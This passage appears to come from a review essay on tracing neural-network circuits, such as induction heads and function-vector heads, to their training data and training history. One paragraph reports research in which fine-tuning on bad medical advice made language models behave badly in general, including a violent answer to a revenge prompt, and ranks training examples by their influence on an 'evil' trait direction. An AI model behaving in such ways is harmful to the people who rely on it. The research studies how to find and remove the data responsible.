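The most informative comparison holds repeated pairs at 9% of the text. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the two values swapped. An induction head copies whenever it finds a match, so it lowers the loss only if copying is right often enough. The comparison is therefore more specific evidence that the heads copy than the finding that repetitive text helps. The need for reliable repetition may also explain why matching phrases was not enough to reproduce the effect of Chen and colleagues' samples. In a file of nearly identical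 XML entries, a sequence that starts to repeat usually continues.

Repetition was not always sufficient. When Aoyama and colleagues made each token independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repeats, no head reached a high prefix-matching score even with both quantities at 0.9. Other measures did show some copying. Near the boundary, the result also depended on whether the vocabulary had categories of similar words and a few very common ones, as natural language does.

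In natural text, the amount of repetition changed how steeply prefix-matching scores rose but did not significantly affect when they started to rise. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that influential samples mainly change the speed of formation. The experiments on $F$ and $R$ used contexts of only 64 tokens, so the exact boundary probably does not apply to large language models.

### Writing text to build the circuit

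If the structure of the text matters more than its meaning, researchers should be able to manufacture text that works. Chen and colleagues gave the top 2,000 samples from the smallest model to another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to fill them in. They inserted the resulting text into the training data of all four models and measured induction scores at the end of the window:

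| Model | Synthetic samples inserted | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Templates based on the 160-million-parameter model's own samples raised its score only to 0.521, less than templates based on the smallest model's samples did. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the same structures drive the circuit at every model size, though it is a single comparison. All these gains were measured while the scores were still rising. At the average rate the smallest model's score rose during its window, its gain amounts to a lead of roughly 160 steps.

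In small amounts, the synthetic text worked better than the natural samples, but at 100,000 samples the natural text worked better. This is probably because the synthetic text's 900 templates offer too little variety. In three of the models, the insertions did not visibly harm general language modelling or factual recall.

In-context learning also rose and fell with the induction heads when the researchers repeated or deleted natural samples in the training data. They call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. But they measured in-context learning with a form of the token-loss difference, which the HAPAX experiments showed to depend heavily on copying. The altered data also trains the rest of the model, so it could affect the score through components other than the induction heads.

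In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested a wider range of abilities. They mixed short snippets into ordinary pretraining, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. The snippets became rarer during training until they disappeared. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and all models of a given size used the same compute. In the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced induction heads in earlier layers. Scores on 14 standard benchmarks hardly changed. On 19 simple tasks with examples in the prompt, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best.

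They then ablated the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores and measured the change in performance on those 19 tasks:

| Model | Natural text only | With copying snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | −4.9% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −10.3% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −14.5% |

Ablating the strongest induction heads reduced performance less in the models trained with snippets than in the natural-text models. Sabry and Belz conclude that text can make a mechanism more visible without making the model rely on it more. The figures are noisy, since ablating random heads in the smallest natural-text model raised its performance by 17%. The snippets also replaced some natural text, and the models trained with them were worse at ordinary prediction. But the difference appeared at all three model sizes, so a higher induction score is poor evidence that a model relies more on its induction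 heads.

Another set of models received snippets that repeated the 20 tokens in reverse order. A head that copied backwards would have helped with these, but scores for such heads stayed close to zero. A model may therefore not learn a mechanism even when it would help it predict the training text.

### Behaviours without a known circuit

Mechanistic data attribution requires a probe, so researchers must already know what the head does. If they don't know the circuit behind a behaviour, they can trace a representation instead. *Concept Influence* uses the standard influence formula with the strength of one direction $v$ in the model's activations as its target, $f_v(x) = \langle v, a_\ell(x)\rangle$, where $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. The direction might represent a trait such as sycophancy.

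In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mixtures of harmless examples and examples of, for instance, bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in general. They ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, then retrained the models without the highest-ranked ones. This reduced the trait more than removing the examples ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a model that behaved worse than one trained on everything.

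The choice of target also changed which training text looked important. One test prompt asked about revenge, and the model's violent answer mentioned identity checks and speech laws in passing. Ordinary influence functions picked out training text about legal terms and tax relief, while the direction-based version picked out text about oppression and crime. A simpler version, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction, was 20 times faster and often worked well. It sometimes failed when the training examples were very different from the test prompts, as with faulty solutions to arithmetic problems.

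Direction-based and ordinary influence scores correlated only moderately (mostly 0.37 to 0.45), yet removing the top examples by either ranking reduced the trait. A successful retraining test therefore does not show that a ranking has found the only set of examples responsible. The same applies to the lists for induction heads. The researchers leave circuits to future work.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) also avoid the need for a known circuit in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They fitted a linear formula that predicts from 75 interpretable features whether a 3-billion-parameter Llama model will refuse a prompt, then estimated how each fine-tuning example would change the formula's coefficients. Removing examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. But on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the formula predicted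 refusals correctly 69.6% of the time, barely better than the 68.0% from always guessing the more common outcome, which limits how much tracing data to its coefficients can explain about the model.

### What an origin adds to an account of function

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish claims about which data contributed, what property of the data explains the contribution, whether changing the data helps, and how the data shape the model's computation. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one does not establish the others. For example, an intervention can succeed even if the idea behind it was wrong. Matlin and colleagues regard the results on induction heads as limited to the models, data and interventions that Chen and colleagues used.

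The retraining tests are weakest as evidence of what a head does. Chen and colleagues built their probe on the assumption that an induction head copies. Retraining showed that the text they found strengthens such heads, but it did not test whether the trained model uses them to copy. Ablations by Sabry and Belz show that this can vary between models with similar-looking heads. The checkpoint studies also found that a head can change its role after it forms, so we may learn little from its original training data about what it does at the end of training.

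Tracing a circuit to its training data is more useful when competing explanations of what the circuit does predict different data. Suppose one explanation is that an attention head copies from context, and another is that it completes common phrases the model has memorised. Repeated text would help with both, so finding it among the influential samples wouldn't distinguish them. Repeated sequences of random tokens would help only with copying, because they contain no common phrases, while phrases that are common across the corpus but appear only once in each context would help only with memorisation. Retraining with more of each kind of text could therefore provide evidence against one of the explanations. Aoyama and colleagues' comparison of frequency with reliability comes closest to this test, because the same amount of repetition formed the circuit only when copying was usually right.

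## Where training history and analysis of the finished model disagree

The longest-running dispute of this kind is over whether induction heads underlie in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggested they might, largely because the heads and the ability appeared together in training. Ablations of finished models have since produced conflicting results, and so have experiments that changed the training data.

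### Ablating induction heads in finished models

Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, replacing each head's output with its average over other text. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

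One set of tasks used made-up labels, so the model could learn their meaning only from the prompt. For example, "X H X H" was labelled "Foo" because it repeats, and "Z E W F" was labelled "Bar". In the word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". The table shows Llama's accuracy with ten examples, in per cent, where guessing gives about 50:

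| Pattern to recognise | Full model | 1% induction heads ablated | 1% random | 3% induction heads ablated | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

In Llama, 1% is only about ten heads. The losses in InternLM2 were mostly smaller but followed the same pattern. Ablating 1% of Llama's heads removed 64% of the benefit of prompt examples on an ordinary task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Ablating random heads removed 12%.

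Crosbie and Shutova then kept the heads but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed a similar one earlier. Doing this to 1% of heads lowered accuracy about as much as fully ablating them. The heads therefore seem to contribute through an induction pattern, though one loose enough to match any fruit with any other fruit. The researchers add that ablating these heads cannot show whether other mechanisms contribute too.

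### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argued that earlier researchers had credited induction heads with the work of function-vector heads. These carry a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. To find them, researchers shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measure how far the correct answer $y$ recovers:

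$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = p\big(y \mid \tilde x,\ a_h := \bar a_h\big) - p\big(y \mid \tilde x\big)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the shuffled prompt, $a_h$ is the head's output, and $\bar a_h$ is its average on intact prompts for the same task. The function vector is the sum of these averages over the highest-scoring heads. In most models, adding this vector to the activations on shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy.

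Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads rank similarly high for function vectors. Ablating many induction heads can therefore remove part of the function-vector mechanism.

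To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, the researchers ablated each type while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy (accuracy with worked examples in the prompt) about as much as ablating random heads, but ablating function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew.

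This comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Researchers select them by their effect on few-shot prompts but select induction heads by where they attend in random text, so we should expect function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

The two kinds of head also seem to overlap too little to explain Crosbie and Shutova's results. If Llama-3-8B resembles the other models, only one or two of the ten heads they removed would be among its top function-vector heads, yet accuracy on the repetition task fell by 32 points. The choice of tasks is a more likely explanation. A label like "Foo" always appears in the examples, so the model has to pick the right label and repeat it. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's test tasks come from a collection that includes many tasks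 whose answers are not in the prompt.

The HAPAX experiments, which removed the training reward for copying, support this reading. When the correct label could appear among the examples, the normal model labelled a text's sentiment correctly 64.6% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the HAPAX model. However, the HAPAX model did better at putting verbs into the past tense. A direct test would be to repeat Crosbie and Shutova's ablations while sparing the function-vector heads.

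*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeats the ablations on depth-grown and looped models and compares them with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. A depth-grown model starts with a few layers and adds more during training by copying blocks of its layers. A looped model applies the same layers several times. In all three, ablating function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did, while ablating induction heads did more harm to the token-loss difference. But at larger ablation sizes, removing induction heads harmed the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, so the balance between the two mechanisms depends partly on how the model is built.

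Their results also suggest that the two measures disagree because harm that is similar early and late in a text cancels out of the token-loss difference. With 9% of heads ablated, the harm from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the first part of a text, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing.

### When each kind of head appears

Yin and Steinhardt also measured both scores at eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000 and were still rising at the end. Many of the final function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and then lost them. None of the final induction heads had a high function-vector score at any checkpoint.

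These dates are hard to reconcile with the view that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as induction scores, so something other than function-vector heads seems to have produced the early gains. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads contributed first and function-vector heads later. This is plausible, because a model can get some answers right by repeating labels. But the function-vector score is a poor guide to when function-vector heads start to matter. It measures how far a head restores the correct answer, so it has to be low while the model still gets most answers wrong.

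Ablating both kinds of head at every checkpoint would be a better test of the early period. For the finished model, the final ablations should take precedence over the dates, because a mechanism that supported few-shot learning at step 2,000 may contribute little to it 140,000 steps later.

Yin and Steinhardt's main conjecture is that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. They also consider that some heads may do both jobs, and that the induction scores of these heads fall as they begin to attend to other things as well. They argue against this because ablating function-vector heads without strong induction scores still does a lot of harm. However, they excluded only the top 2% of induction heads, and most function-vector heads fall a little below that cut-off, so many of the heads they ablated could still have been doing both jobs.

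One proposed test of the stepping-stone idea is to remove induction heads during training, and HAPAX comes close to doing this. Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model and remained important for abstractive tasks, so the usual burst of strong induction heads is not a necessary step. A weaker version of the idea could still be right, because HAPAX did not eliminate prefix matching.

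### Two training experiments that seem to conflict

Mechanistic data attribution and HAPAX appear to support opposite conclusions about what induction heads contribute during training. In the mechanistic data attribution study, Chen and colleagues repeated or deleted the text that most influenced induction heads, and the models' in-context learning score rose or fell as the heads strengthened or weakened. In HAPAX, abstractive in-context learning survived even though copying was much weaker.

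The results are compatible because the two groups measured different abilities. The score in the data attribution study is

$$L_{500} - \overline{L}_{0:50}$$

where $\overline{L}_{0:50}$ is the average loss over roughly the first 50 tokens, and a lower score means more in-context learning. This is the token-loss difference with its sign reversed and a slightly different starting point. Few word pairs have repeated within the first 50 tokens, so copying helps little there and much more at position 500.

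Suppose copying could predict the 500th token in 30% of passages, and induction heads lower the loss on those tokens from 3 nats to 1. The average loss at position 500 then falls by 0.6 nats, even if the model gets no better at predicting anything else. That is more than the token-loss difference of 0.4 nats that Olsson and colleagues measured after the transition. When Şahin and colleagues left out samples in which copying could help, the sudden rise in the score disappeared, which showed that copying has this effect in real models.

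The data attribution result is therefore evidence that induction heads improve the prediction of repeated text. Chen and colleagues did not test abstractive tasks, and their models would probably have done poorly on them because the models they retrained had at most 160 million parameters. Şahin and colleagues' normal model had a billion parameters and averaged only 15.1% on abstractive tasks after 19,900 steps when the examples excluded the answer.

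The altered text may also have changed the score without acting through the induction heads. For example, it could have strengthened other heads that detect repetition, or taught the MLP layers the format of XML files. Chen and colleagues accept that "latent confounders remain a possibility". Their random controls show that the choice of text matters, but not which parts of the model it works through. If ablating the induction heads in both the altered and unaltered models removed the difference in score, the heads would probably account for it.

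HAPAX has the same weakness, since it also changes what the rest of the model learns, but this weakens its conclusion less. A single model that learns abstractive tasks without the usual copying transition is enough to show that this is possible, whereas showing that induction heads caused an improvement requires ruling out other ways the data could have affected the score. That model may still use a different mechanism from normal ones, but Yin and Steinhardt's ablations reduce this doubt, because they found that large, normally trained models do not depend much on their induction heads for few-shot tasks either.

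Training experiments and static ablations are thus both evidence against the claim that induction heads underlie in-context learning in general. All of these results fit the narrower claim that induction heads produce much of the gain from repeated text and help when the model can copy its answer from the prompt.

### Neurons that respond to a single class

Image classifiers contain many neurons that respond mainly to one class, such as a breed of dog. These neurons are easy to interpret, so researchers often used them to explain what a network was doing. A common measure is the class selectivity index:

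$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. If these are 3 and 1, the index is 0.5. It is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

Earlier ablations had suggested that finished networks hardly need selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) pointed out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation cannot show whether a network has to learn selectivity. It can also miss a useful property that several neurons share, because removing one of them has little effect. They therefore added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded average selectivity.

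A ResNet-18 classifier trained on small images from 200 classes improved from 51.6% to 53.6% accuracy when the penalty reduced its average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22. A ResNet-20 trained on an easier dataset lost only about 2 points when its selectivity fell nearly to zero. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in both networks. The researchers also checked whether the networks had merely moved the selectivity into combinations of neurons. The most selective combinations they could find also became less selective, except in the last two layers.

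This left open why networks learn a property they do not need. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 classifiers through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, the neurons' class selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and then fell over the next few. A strong penalty on selectivity from the start of training lowered accuracy throughout, but the same penalty did little harm if it began after one to five epochs. The researchers conclude that class-selective neurons are left over from a short early period in which the network needed them.

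Comparing an early penalty with a late one is a good design because the network can adapt to a late penalty but not to ablation after training. The result is strong evidence that the network does not need this selectivity after the first epoch.

This result is weaker evidence that the network needed selectivity before then. At a penalty strength of 1, starting the penalty immediately made little difference, which agrees with Leavitt and Morcos. The main experiments used a strength of 20, at which an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss. That is about the classification loss of a network guessing among 1,000 classes ($\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$). A term that large could disrupt early learning whatever property it targeted. Rewarding selectivity at strengths of 10 and 20 for the first four epochs also did serious harm. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that the network naturally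 learns roughly the right amount of selectivity, but we would also expect this harm if any strong extra term disrupts the start of training. Testing a penalty of similar size on an unrelated property would help distinguish these explanations.

When the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, networks also recovered, but slowly, over 20 or more epochs. Early selectivity may therefore help, but it isn't strictly necessary. Ablation gives some independent support for its early role, since removing selective neurons did more harm in early epochs than in later ones, most clearly in two of the three groups of layers. But removing random neurons did even more harm at every stage.

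Saphra uses these selective neurons as a warning against studying only finished models. The example supports that warning less well than it seems to, because ablations of finished networks had already shown that the neurons mattered little. Training history offered an explanation of why they were there. But it does not support calling all such neurons leftovers, because in the last group of layers selectivity stayed high and, throughout training, removing selective neurons did more harm than removing random ones.

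### Whether the weights settle the question

A sceptic could object that training history would add nothing to a complete analysis of the weights, because the weights determine everything a network computes.

Nobody has a complete analysis of a language model. Tests of the finished model cover a limited range of inputs and interventions, and several explanations can pass all of them, as with the 85 perfect circuits in a tiny XOR network. Training history can then help choose between them if it is more likely under one explanation than another.

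Take again the attention head that might either copy from context or complete memorised phrases, and suppose the two explanations are equally plausible after static tests. Suppose also that extra training text made of repeated random tokens would strengthen the head with a probability of 0.9 if it copies and 0.3 if it completes memorised phrases. If the head does get stronger, the probability that it copies rises from 0.5 to

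$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5 + 0.3\times0.5} = 0.75$$

The finished model's weights haven't changed, but the researchers know more about what the weights do. If a static test had already ruled out memorised phrases, the training result would have added nothing. In this example, running the finished model on repeated random tokens and ablating the head would take less work and be more decisive. So when a static test can separate two explanations, its result should count for more than how well each explanation fits the training history. Training history is most useful when nobody has thought of such a test, and it can help researchers find one, as curves of the local learning coefficient did for the multigram circuit.

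The objection also does not apply to claims about what training tends to produce, such as the claim that induction heads form because text repeats itself. Biderman and colleagues argue that an account of the training process, unlike an account of one finished model, can apply to any model the process produces. They also point out that researchers who compare random seeds implicitly treat details that vary between seeds as noise. This is reasonable for a claim about training in general, but someone studying a particular model may need exactly those details.

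### How training history can mislead

A circuit may need a component to form but rely on it very little later. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that ablating certain induction heads greatly reduced copying soon after the heads formed but made almost no difference in the finished model. Judging these heads by their early role would therefore overstate how much the finished model depends on them for copying.

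*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* gives a biological example of the same delay. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with markings unique to each female, which help her recognise eggs that a cuckoo finch has laid in her nest. When host species like this spread to islands without such parasites, their eggs lose the markings gradually over generations, and until then the markings have a known origin but no current use.

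The opposite mistake is to assume that a part still does what it did when it first appeared. Certain Pythia heads looked like induction heads at step 10,000 but ended up as function-vector heads. Similarly, a head in a copied layer may come to do something its ancestor did not. Kapl and colleagues traced the 12 strongest induction heads in their depth-grown model back through the copied layers to four heads in the original four-layer network. Ten of the 12 came from two heads that already had high prefix-matching scores before any copying. The other two came from heads with low scores and developed the induction pattern later.

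Ablation can also mislead if the rest of the network has adapted to a part that it no longer needs. The late penalty in the class-selectivity experiments suggests a test in which researchers suppress the part and continue training. If performance holds up, the network either did not need the part or could easily replace it. If performance falls and stays low, the part probably still has a use. To test induction heads this way, researchers could train a model normally until its abstractive abilities are well established, then stop rewarding it for copying.
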